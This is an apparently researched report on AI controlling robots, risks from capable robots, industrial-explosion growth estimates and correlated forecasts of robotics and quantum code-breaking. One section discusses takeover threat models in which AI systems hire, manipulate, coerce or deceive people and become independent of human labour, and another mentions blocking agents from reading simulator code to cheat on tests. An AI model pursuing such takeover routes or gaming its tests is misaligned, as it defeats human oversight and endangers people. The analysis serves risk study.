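The Foundation's article nevertheless describes ways frontier models could overtake specialised robot models. They might control robots directly, or make the high-level decisions and leave the movements to a simpler model. They might also build simulations realistic enough to replace most real-world practice, infer people's movements from ordinary videos, or invent better training methods. A robotics company could then improve its robots soon after the release of a new general model, without first collecting thousands of hours of data. Forecasts that extrapolate from today's methods would underestimate such progress.

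This argument depends on whether existing data contain the information that robots need. A video of someone lifting an egg shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. A very capable model might infer the force from how the skin deforms and from its training data on eggshells. If it couldn't, someone would have to measure the force. The article treats this as a serious possibility and adds that coding agents, though very useful elsewhere, had not yet greatly accelerated robotics. It also notes that specialised robot models might become good enough on their own before general models could overtake them.

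### General models at the controls

The most direct test is to connect a general model to a robot. Early in 2026, this worked mainly with help that a real robot would not have. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent did well on several sets of simulated tasks, but the agent received exact information from the simulator instead of working everything out from camera images. The researchers thought such agents were better suited to generating training data than to controlling a robot in real time.

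In July, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a broader test in which successive general models operated simulated robots, including an arm in a kitchen. The models saw camera images and chose each movement of the arm. They completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks, though the newer models more often reached and grasped the right object. None could make a humanoid robot stand up from the floor.

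Speed was a basic obstacle for legged robots, which can't wait for the next command as an arm bolted to a table can. Controlling them in real time would require about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to five seconds. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while the models worked, so even the poor results were an upper limit on how well the models would perform in real time.

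How the model was connected to the robot mattered as much as which model was used. A cursor that reported the object and distance at a chosen point in the image raised the success rate of Anthropic's Mythos Preview from 6% to 32% on ten tasks. General models did much better when they supervised a specialised robot model than when they worked alone, but the specialised model did better still without supervision, partly because the general models overruled it when it was right. Supervision helped on three new tasks that the specialised model could not do at all, although only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of them.

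*VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) took the idea of a better connection further. Its program draws a virtual gripper on top of the camera view. The AI agent moves the virtual gripper, checks the result and can correct it any number of times before the real gripper moves to the chosen position. The agent then looks at the scene again. None of this required robot training. On six simulated tabletop tasks, OpenAI's agent succeeded 38% of the time with the model Terra 5.6, 73% with Sol 5.6 and 100% with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models showed a similar trend. The researchers also used the system to drive a real mobile robot through five tasks.

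This is the best evidence so far that a stronger general model can make a robot more capable without new robot data, but the test was small and slow. Each model had ten attempts at each task, so a perfect score is 60 successes. An attempt could last up to an hour, or two hours for the longest task, while a person could put a bowl on a plate in two seconds. A successful attempt typically cost a few dollars. Terra and Sol are also tiers of the same generation, so only the step to Astra compares successive generations.

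In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had Astra state a short-term aim with every movement, such as gripping a lid, and then checked whether the movement achieved it. Across 12 benchmarks, half of the successful attempts included at least one failed movement that Astra later made up for. It recovered from 58% of all failed movements. Attempts without any failed movement succeeded 75% of the time, and those with one or two succeeded 40% of the time. This ability to recover matters because many robots trained by imitation go further wrong after a mistake, which puts them in a situation they never saw in training.

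Most of Astra's failures were physical. It lost its grip, misaligned tightly fitting parts or bumped into things. Only 0.2% of failed movements involved a different object, category or order from the one Astra had stated. That figure probably understates errors of understanding, since Astra could choose the wrong object, state that choice and then carry it out correctly. Astra also judged its own movements, although Du and colleagues checked its judgements against 400 human-labelled examples. They cite several reports of Astra outperforming specialised robot models, but their own comparison used specialised models that nobody had adjusted to the tasks, as developers normally do before using them.

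If general models become reliable robot operators, the ability could spread quickly. Isola, a researcher at MIT, points out in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) that robot intelligence has mostly run on the robot itself, in a version tailored to each type of robot. A general model runs in a data centre and needs only access to the robot's sensors and motors, which a software update might provide. One new model could then improve many kinds of existing robots. Isola adds that robots controlled this way are still far less capable than dedicated systems, and that delays and lower reliability matter most where mistakes are dangerous.

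### Hands, parts and testing

Better software can get more out of existing hardware than experts expected. A roboticist who designed a set of difficult tasks for humanoid robots thought that some of them, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did them with cameras alone. He told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do. But Astra's alignment failures were most common with tight-fitting parts, and the gripper often blocks the camera's view of the point of contact.

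Touch sensors are also among the parts that manufacturers cannot yet mass-produce for humanoids. VerWey reports that financial analysts named only two other serious bottlenecks, a view he describes as optimistic. These are sensors that measure force and twisting in every direction, and planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong straight push. Robot makers use different designs, so suppliers often produce only hundreds or thousands of each part. They earn little on such small batches and have little money to invest in better parts. Asian and European companies control the supply of key components, so an American lead in AI models does not automatically bring a lead in robots.

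According to VerWey, standard chips provide enough on-board computing power for most current robots. A model with three billion weights takes up about six gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a small computer. A frontier model is much larger, so a robot that depends on one needs a network connection and has to cope with delays and interruptions. Robots will probably combine a small on-board model for balance and grip with a large remote one for choosing what to do next.

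Price and battery life also limit how fast robots can spread. Humanoids sold for an average of up to $200,000 in 2024, according to the Stanford review, although Rivière and Denain list models for $13,500 and $20,000. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge. A company can update a robot's model overnight but may wait years for a better hand, because batteries, motors and sensors improve far more slowly than software.

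Testing is slow for the same reason. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, from the newsletter itcanthink, notes that evaluating a robot requires either large-scale simulation or real hardware, and that someone has to reset the real scene after each attempt. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a company needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At two minutes each, including the reset, this takes 100 hours on one robot, and an important software change may mean starting again. A developer can run 3,000 tests of a chatbot in minutes. Tests in simulation are faster than tests on real robots, but Hu and colleagues had to block their agents' access to files because the agents might otherwise have read the objects' exact positions from the simulator's code.

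### What would show a tighter link

The clearest sign that progress in AI carries over to robots would be a robot that improves with every new general model while its hardware, its tasks and its connection to the model stay the same, and nobody collects new robot data. Hu and colleagues' results resemble this, but three of their six tasks come from a benchmark published in 2023, which the newer models may have encountered in training. Astra's perfect score on a task the researchers invented, arranging coloured blocks into a rainbow, is more convincing. Developers might also have trained a general model on robot data without saying so. VerWey notes that OpenAI reportedly reopened its robotics division in early 2025. A stronger test would use new tasks on physical robots and require the developer to disclose any robot data used in training.

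A second sign would be that companies need less practice data for each new task after switching to a stronger general model. GEN-1 needs only one hour of robot data per task, but Generalist attributes this to its own physical data and methods, so it is better evidence of progress in robotics than in general AI. It would also be significant if a model trained only in an AI-built simulation worked on real robots at the first attempt, particularly with soft or slippery objects.

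In commercial use, the most useful measure is how much human help each robot needs. A drop across several companies within months of a major model release would be evidence that progress in AI was reaching workplaces. Rising sales would be weaker evidence if each robot still needed as much help from remote operators.

In the toy model of linked growth, c represents how much AI helps the slower technology. For robots, its value currently depends on the kind of work. It seems to be rising for slow tabletop tasks where mistakes can be corrected, and it is much lower for walking, delicate assembly and anything that has to happen quickly. If general models are much stronger in 2028 but robot makers still need as many demonstrations and remote operators as they do now, the link between AI and robotics will have proved weak for commercial work.

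## What capable robots would add to the risks from AI

Robots are not yet dexterous, quick and cheap enough to do most physical work. If that changes, AI systems could injure people directly and would depend less on human workers, and robots could build the factories that make more robots. Today's robots provide some evidence about injuries, but the arguments about dependence and growth concern robots that nobody has built yet.

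### Mistakes that injure people

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) sorts the risks from AI systems with bodies into physical, informational, economic and social ones. It acknowledges that many of these extend risks that chatbots already pose, but a person can't ignore a robot's mistake the way they can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. A household robot that doesn't understand sloping surfaces, for example, might put a full glass of milk on a tilted table. In another hypothetical example from the paper, a group of robots get stuck in a jam and run people over while trying to free themselves.

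Such accidents can result from a badly specified goal, a broken part, or a difference between the real world and the simulator in which the robot learned. People can also cause harm on purpose, since they can sometimes make a robot break its safety rules by giving it certain instructions or placing objects in view of its camera. A household robot carries its cameras and microphones from room to room, so anyone with access to the recordings learns far more than they would from a fixed security camera.

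The humanoid incidents of 2026 were mostly minor. In June a robot, probably a Unitree G1, kicked a small child in the stomach while performing martial arts at a public show in Xinjiang, China. Local media reported no serious injury, according to Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Engineers said the robot was working "as intended", according to Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026). If so, the mistake was letting a child stand within the robot's reach, which a fence would have prevented.

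*Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, describes two more cases. At a demonstration in China, reported in September, a humanoid kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. In an electronics shop in the Russian city of Saratov, a customer pushed a robot, which then walked towards him and made kicking movements until staff stopped it. As Adevărul notes, the recording doesn't show that the robot decided to attack. Its programming, its contact sensors or a remote operator could explain the movements.

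These videos don't show how often robots hurt people. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. This is better evidence, but a company that brings in robots may also make its human staff work faster, which could cause some of the injuries.

The number of injuries depends on how many robots there are as well as on how safe each one is. Suppose a hypothetical robot works 20 hours a day and injures someone once every 100,000 hours. A household with one robot would expect an injury about every 14 years, but a million such robots would injure 73,000 people a year. Stopping a robot in an emergency can also be dangerous. Unlike a factory arm, which can stay where it is, a two-legged robot that loses power falls over and may land on someone.

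Armed drones already use AI. Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that militaries had deployed AI-controlled drones, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet in wide use in combat. As long as each drone needs a human operator, an army can use only as many drones at once as it has operators, and any operator can refuse an order. Full autonomy would remove both limits.

### An AI system that needs human hands

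Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI in January 2026 on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. To do so, it would need robots that could maintain power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from them and build data centres. No AI system is anywhere near this today. The argument, mentioned earlier, that dependence on people restrains AI systems has four premises:

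1. AI systems run on chips that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and that eventually wear out.
2. People do essential parts of the work that provides all this.
3. No machines could take over if those people stopped.
4. An AI system with long-term goals has to keep running to achieve them.

An AI system with long-term goals therefore has a strong reason not to kill the people who maintain it. These premises alone are not enough to conclude that people could also stop a harmful system by withholding their work.

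In Cotra and Lee's 2026 interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track that number over time.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, reached a similar view of the third premise after his team studied how AI could cause human extinction. He summarised the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so an AI system would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. The team therefore listed the ability to operate without human support among four requirements, along with an objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions.

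The fourth premise fails for a system that doesn't need to survive. Someone might instruct an AI system to cause as much damage as possible in a week, and the prospect of a power cut a month later would not deter it. The argument also covers only harm that would disable the workforce. A system could steal money or help a dictator without risking its electricity supply.

Withholding labour is difficult even if all four premises are true. The workers have to know that something is wrong, agree on what to do and accept the consequences. The power stations that supply data centres also supply hospitals, so a general strike would itself be a disaster. A few technicians could disconnect one data centre much more easily, but that only works if the system has no copies elsewhere.

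### Whether AI could hire, persuade or deceive people

The main objection is that an AI system without robots can get people to do its physical work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, in a legal argument from April 2026, puts it strongly: an agent that hires people gains every physical ability a person has, including driving and moving objects. (*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) is concerned with crimes, for which a few hired people may be enough.)

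RentAHuman, a marketplace where software can post tasks and pay people to do them, opened in February 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks that were publicly visible on one day that month. Of these, 99 (32.7%) were posted through software connections rather than the ordinary website. This doesn't prove that AI systems were acting on their own, since a person can use the same connections. The median pay was $25 per worker. Some tasks involved fraud, impersonation or gathering information about places. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 tasks with only one false alarm, but the site had no such screening.

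Workers could not easily tell who was hiring them. The site's records labelled 300 of the posters as human, including every one that used a software connection, and workers saw only the description of their own task. Someone who collects a parcel may not know that the errand is one step in a harmful plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a filter would therefore have to check combinations of harmless-looking tasks. It also warns against generalising from this marketplace until other researchers repeat the study on other platforms and over a longer period.

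RentAHuman may not get much work done. Of 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no recorded worker. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) suggests that its reporter earned nothing in that time. But people were willing to do the work, as the median task attracted 29 applications.

Maintaining an industrial economy would be far harder for an AI system than hiring someone for an errand. If it needed 20 million workers at $30,000 a year each, their wages would total $600 billion a year. But employers already pay people to do this work, so the system would not have to recruit them or find the money. Most engineers at a power station don't think of themselves as helping AI, and the system would only have to avoid giving them a reason to stop. Whether AI's need for human workers protects people therefore depends on whether they notice the danger.

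Cotra accepts much of this objection. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that AI systems might manipulate or coerce people into building what they need, and could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on human labour. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* adds that such a system would not need to act quickly, because people who had lost control would probably not regain it. On this view, AI's dependence on people could make extinction less likely without preventing a takeover.

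Robots would reduce the number of people an AI system needs, and AI's own knowledge would reduce how skilled they have to be. In the interview, Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks the number would stay far higher because people have to be on site for work such as running a mine in Chile or crawling under floors to connect cables. If 30 million people are needed now and robots take over 99% of the work, 300,000 people around the world would still be needed. But Lee agrees that unskilled people with cameras and earpieces might be able to follow an AI system's instructions a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes they would refuse.

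Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. One of his reasons is tacit knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial incentive to train AI on that knowledge, and that future systems may be much better at learning by trial and error. Her reply is more persuasive for chip factories, where there is more money to be made, than for the thousands of obscure suppliers they depend on.

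### The three stages of an industrial explosion

How long people would keep this leverage depends partly on how fast robots could multiply. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) set out the case for very fast growth. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They describe three stages.

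AI-directed human labour comes first because it doesn't require better robots. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems coordinate whole factories and tell workers how to do each job. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and that office workers switching to manual jobs might double the workforce. Together these would multiply physical output by 12, which they round to 10. The gain happens only once, and the estimate is probably generous, because the best firms often have better equipment as well as better management, and AI instructions can't give other firms that equipment.

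Fully autonomous factories follow when robots can do all the remaining physical work, including building more robots. This requires a network of mines, factories and vehicles that can together produce everything in the network; no single robot has to copy itself. Many of the first robots may be humanoid because existing workplaces suit human bodies, but later factories could use whatever shapes work best.

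The last stage is nanotechnology, in which machines on the scale of atoms can build a wide range of objects. Small things tend to reproduce faster, partly because having more surface relative to their volume lets them absorb material more quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use these examples to suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. The examples show that fast copying is possible, but these organisms only reproduce themselves, while this stage requires tiny machines that can also make other things, such as turbines and chips.

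They expect this to start later than an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems can do AI research, because AI research takes place on computers, involves a narrower range of tasks and leaves plenty of written records for AI to learn from. They also expect the industrial explosion to be slower. By their estimates, AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI model at once, but would need years to manufacture millions of copies of a new robot.

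### Where the one-year estimates come from

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that, with abundant AI but only today's physical technology, autonomous factories could double the stock in about a year.

One way to estimate how quickly factories could reproduce themselves is to compare the value of their output with the value of their physical capital. US manufacturing has physical capital worth about 2.1 times the value it adds each year, so if it produced only more factories and machines, it would need about two years to duplicate itself. Running day and night would roughly make up for the costs this estimate leaves out, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four.

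The other estimate is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and twice as productively does $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months. Growth at that pace would require building new factories within weeks, which would be very expensive. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one. Their appendix nevertheless concludes that initial doubling times are likely to be "on the order of a few years", which is longer than the figure in the main text.

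Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, published by the newsletter AI Frontiers, makes a more detailed calculation. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A single imaginary industry shows the principle. For every dollar of yearly output, let a be the cost of materials and parts, w the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and k the value of the equipment it needs. Robots and chips count as equipment, so there are no wages. If the owners reinvest everything that is left, output grows at the rate

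g = (1 − a − w) / k

If a is 0.50, w is 0.05 and k is 0.65, then g is about 0.69, and output doubles every year. For many industries, the method finds the fastest rate at which all can grow together without any running short of what it buys from the others.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If it reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories are of little use without extra workers. He assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, which he argues could also operate robots, but no other new technology.

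The two estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for helping to bring the factory comparison to their attention, and both estimates rely on American data about output and capital. Binder's tables are still an improvement because they can reveal a shortage in one industry that an average would hide. However, the tables are from 2017 and can't show whether robots will be able to do the work.

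Binder also considers how growth would begin in today's economy, which has few autonomous robots and not enough of the machine tools needed to make them. Overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for machinery, and factories might even hire more people during the boom.

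### From a million robots to a billion

Growing from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings. How long this takes depends on whether growth speeds up. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

| Doubling time | Time from one million to one billion |
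|---|---|
| Six years, as in the last doubling | 60 years |
| Three years | 30 years |
| One year | 10 years |
| One year at first, halving after every five doublings | 7.5 years |
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings | 5.4 years |
| One year at first, halving after every doubling | 2 years |

If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be only 32 million after five years, about 3% of the billion reached after ten. Half of the billion would be added in the tenth year. People who waited until robots were widespread before responding would therefore have very little time.

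AI might become independent of human labour long before there are a billion robots. If tens of millions of people now do the work AI depends on, and one robot can replace one person, 32 million robots might be enough. Going from one million robots to 32 million takes only five doublings, so the robots' lack of skill could be a bigger obstacle than their number.

### Materials, energy, permits, hands and customers

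Exponential growth in physical things always meets limits, so critics ask what would run out first. Davidson and Hadshar reply that people have so far got around every shortage of materials by using less, finding substitutes or improving mining. Binder adds that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth. These are good arguments that material shortages would not stop growth altogether, but they are less convincing about its speed, because past economies had decades to find substitutes and an economy that doubles every year would not have that long.

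In principle, energy is a distant limit on the number of robots. If humanoid robots used 100 watts each, as much as a human body, 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth could run 100 trillion of them. A billion would need 100 gigawatts, roughly the output of a hundred large nuclear reactors, not counting the factories. Building that capacity takes time, so electricity grows slowly at first in Binder's model. He expects cheap oil to run short after output has grown severalfold, and estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

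Governments could refuse permits for the mines, power lines and factories. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but thinks it probably wouldn't stop growth, since a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its rivals. This argument holds only if at least one country with enough land, energy and industry allows the robots, and other countries either keep trading with it or are unable to stop it.

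The objection about dexterity is stronger. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one of Unitree's robot hands has 94 sensors. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 could lift nine and another advanced robot hand only four. AI can suggest better designs, but engineers still have to build a hand and use it for a month to find out whether it lasts.

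One reader of the magazine replied that people quickly learn to operate remote-controlled robots, so very capable AI should be able to pilot existing ones. Binder similarly notes that people with simple hook prostheses have farmed and welded, and that operators have handled radioactive material with remote arms since the late 1940s. Factories could also redesign tools to attach directly to a robot. These replies show that clumsy robots could do a great deal of industrial work, but not that they could do all of it, which would be necessary for AI to do without people.

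Binder argues that a few tasks that robots can't do would not prevent rapid growth. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can take it on, and production can grow 20-fold, or slightly more than four doublings, before labour runs short. But this works only if workers such as former truck drivers can do the remaining task. If that task is repairing chip-making machines, which takes years to learn, the shortage would begin much earlier.

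Robots also have to be worth buying. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. A robot that does only two hours of human work a day, like the slower machines described earlier, earns $60 a day and takes 500 days to pay for itself, not counting repairs. Lee doubts that a robot would be economically viable if it had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor.

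The last limit is demand. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Consumers could therefore absorb three or four doublings, provided they had the money, which is uncertain if robots have taken their jobs. Growth beyond that would depend on new products, or on governments and companies that kept investing because their rivals did. In the second case, the extra output might well be weapons and more factories.

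### How robots could speed up AI

Robots could also drive growth in AI, whereas the first two views of growth treat AI as the cause and robots as the effect. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a loop in which robots build chip factories, the chips run more and better AI, and the AI designs better robots. Robots could also build the power stations that data centres need.

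This loop is slow because building a chip factory takes years, whereas training a new AI model takes about three months. Davidson and colleagues still think it about 80% likely that the loop could make AI progress accelerate by itself, setting aside regulation and conflict. They reason that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in the robots makes the next doubling faster. In AI research, by contrast, good ideas may become harder to find.

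They estimate that the energy available on Earth would allow chip production to grow by a factor of about 100,000, or nearly 17 doublings. They treat a 1,000-fold increase in effective computing power (the number of chips multiplied by gains in efficiency) as equivalent to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. More chips alone would thus allow slightly less than two such jumps, which would take about 17 years at one doubling a year.

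Robots might not speed up AI at first. Davidson and colleagues note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months in recent years, and use this as a rough guide to the number of chips. An economy of robots that doubled every year would only match that pace. It would help later, by keeping growth going after the chip industry had run short of workers, factories and electricity.

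It is also unclear whether a lack of workers limits chip production. In their interview, Lee suspects that factories have already automated most routine tasks and that expertise is the scarce resource. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to outgrow production, which would make it very profitable to build factories faster. In the toy model of linked growth, b is therefore close to zero for robots today.

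### Who would control the factories

If robots matter this much to AI, the countries that lead in AI research may not stay ahead. Davidson and colleagues think that an explosion driven by software alone would most likely happen in the United States and might concentrate power in a single company. One that also needed mines, power stations and factories would involve many more countries and favour those that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. In the podcast discussion *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to advanced AI but still win the industrial race.

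A small lead could have large effects. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before an equally large rival will produce four times as much as that rival for as long as both keep growing at that rate. Binder points out that military power still rests on industrial capacity, and that a small population would no longer limit the size of an army.

Dependence on human labor protects people from their rulers as well as from AI systems. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder argues that this has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers who live off oil revenue can more easily ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. Perlo and colleagues add that employers would have less reason to respond to workers' needs, and that robots might help someone carry out a coup. Even robots with no goals of their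 own would create these risks if they obeyed only a few people.

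## Forecasting technologies that affect one another

Most forecasts cover one technology at a time. Quantum experts estimate when someone will break a common encryption key, roboticists estimate when a robot will cope with an unfamiliar kitchen, and a planner treats the two estimates as independent. If AI speeds up both fields, the planner will misjudge how likely the two advances are to arrive together, even if each estimate is right.

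### Two forecasts with a shared cause

Suppose an official wants to know the chance that a code-breaking quantum computer and capable household robots will both exist within ten years. She puts the chance of the quantum computer at 39%, the figure from the 2025 survey mentioned earlier, and the chance of the robots at 40%. Apart from the survey figure, the numbers in this example are invented. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.39 × 0.40, or 15.6%, and the chance of neither is 0.61 × 0.60, or 36.6%.

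Now suppose that both technologies depend on AI, and that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Fast progress raises the chances to 60% for the quantum computer and 65% for robots, while slow progress lowers them to 18% and 15%. Within each scenario, the two outcomes are independent.

| | Quantum computer | Robots | Both | Only one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 39% | 40% | 16% | 48% | 37% |
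| Fast AI progress | 60% | 65% | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Slow AI progress | 18% | 15% | 3% | 28% | 70% |
| Average of fast and slow | 39% | 40% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

The separate forecasts are still 39% and 40%, but the chance of getting both technologies has risen by a third, and the chance of getting neither has also risen. An official who assumed the two were independent would overestimate the chance of getting just one. She would prepare too little for dealing with both at once and underestimate the chance that her preparations are premature.

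The size of the effect follows from a short formula. If w is the probability of fast AI progress, and ΔQ and ΔR are the differences that fast progress makes to the quantum computer and to robots, then

P(both) − P(Q) × P(R) = w(1 − w) × ΔQ × ΔR

In this example the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.42 × 0.50, or about 5 percentage points, and the chance of neither rises by the same amount. If AI made no difference to one of the technologies, the product would be zero and the official could safely treat them as independent. The product can also be negative. If an AI boom drew money and engineers away from quantum computing, and the 60% and the 18% were swapped, the chance of both would fall to about 10% and the chance of neither to 31%.

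The link also affects how the official should revise her forecasts after news. If she became certain that capable robots would arrive within the ten years, she should raise her estimate for the quantum computer from 39% to about 52%, because the robots would be evidence of fast AI progress. But she shouldn't raise the 39% just because AI helps to design quantum computers. A forecast that isn't conditional on the pace of AI progress should already average over fast and slow scenarios, so she would be counting AI's help twice unless the experts had overlooked it.

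### The survey behind the 39%

Ostrovsky does not name the survey that produced the 39%. It is probably the one in Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, in which 26 experts gave an average chance of 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15. The midpoint of the ten-year range is 38.5%.

The range of 28–49% mostly reflects the width of the probability bands the experts chose from, so it is not a margin of error. The middle band, for example, ran from 30% to 70%. The "optimistic" average uses the upper ends of the chosen bands, and the "pessimistic" average uses the lower ends. The experts' individual estimates varied much more widely than this range. According to Ivezic (2026), in a review also called *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 13 of them put the ten-year chance at about 50% or higher, including six who put it above 70%, while seven put it at 5% or less.

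*Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) reported averages of 19% and 34% in the previous round. Ivezic seems to overstate the problem in warning that, with so few respondents, two or three people changing bands could produce a striking jump. If three of the 26 moved from the band ending at 30% to the one ending at 70%, the optimistic average would rise by less than five points. It actually rose by 15, which would require about ten people to make that move. A change in who answered could still explain part of the rise, because the panel shrank from 32 to 26.

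Mosca and Piani asked experts about a machine that can factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours. A neutral-atom computer that needed ten days to break an elliptic-curve key would not count, although it could forge software signatures for a fleet of robots. If the experts are right about RSA, the chance of a dangerous machine is therefore somewhat higher than the survey's figure. None of the respondents was based in China. Mosca and Piani also work for a company that sells protection against quantum attacks, as the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses. Ivezic runs a consultancy in the same field.

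### When the requirement falls as the hardware grows

Suppose the best quantum computer has 1,000 qubits, breaking a key takes a million, and hardware doubles every two years. The machine has to grow 1,000-fold, which takes ten doublings, or about 20 years. But researchers keep finding ways to break keys with fewer qubits. If the requirement also halves every year, the wait falls to less than seven years.

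In general, if H is the number of qubits available, R the number required, h the doubling time of the hardware and r the halving time of the requirement, the wait is

log₂(R/H) / (1/h + 1/r)

The table applies this to the same starting point.

| Requirement | Wait | Qubits needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at a million | 20 years | 1,000,000 |
| Halves every 20 years | 18 years | 530,000 |
| Halves every four years | 13 years | 100,000 |
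| Halves every year | 6.6 years | 10,000 |
| Halves every year, but never falls below 100,000 | 13 years | 100,000 |

*Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026) forecasts the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum using a range of four to 20 years for the number of qubits needed in an attack to halve. That looks slow compared with the estimates for RSA-2048, which halved about every 17 months between 2019 and 2025. However, two estimates do not establish a trend, and the later design would take longer to run.

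The last row of the table matters because requirements cannot fall for ever. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, saw no way to reduce his estimate by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. The estimate of 98,000 qubits, which came less than a year later, relied on what Ivezic calls aggressive assumptions, so Gidney's statement may still be correct as worded. But a forecaster who had treated it as a lower limit for every kind of quantum computer would have been wrong within months.

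Progress of this kind also comes in jumps. In the example with a fixed requirement, a single paper that cut the requirement tenfold would immediately shorten the wait by nearly seven years, even if the hardware stayed the same. Forecasters could not predict that jump from a chart of qubit counts.

A quantum computer must work reliably as well as have enough qubits, so Gershteyn and Alber add two to 12 years between the first machine with enough qubits and a reliable one of that size.

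The performance required of a robot can also change, either up or down. A laundry can lower the requirement without improving its robot by giving it only identical towels, while a family that expects the same robot to fold a child's dress raises it. Someone who forecasts only the success rate on a standard test may therefore predict that rate correctly but misjudge the robot's sales.

### Results that outsiders cannot see

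Forecasters can use only what researchers publish. Ostrovsky reports that before the Oratomic team released its design for a neutral-atom code-breaking quantum computer, it briefed US officials and considered which parts of its methods it could responsibly make public. Most of the 22 experts who answered a question about secret research in Mosca and Piani's survey thought such research could shift the timeline by two years or more.

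The effect of secrecy on a forecast depends on what is hidden. In the example where the requirement halves every year, suppose researchers keep the latest year of algorithm improvements secret. Outsiders then believe the attack needs twice as many qubits as it does, and their forecast is about eight months late. If a government laboratory is two years ahead of the published record in both algorithms and hardware, and improves at the same pace, the forecast is two years late.

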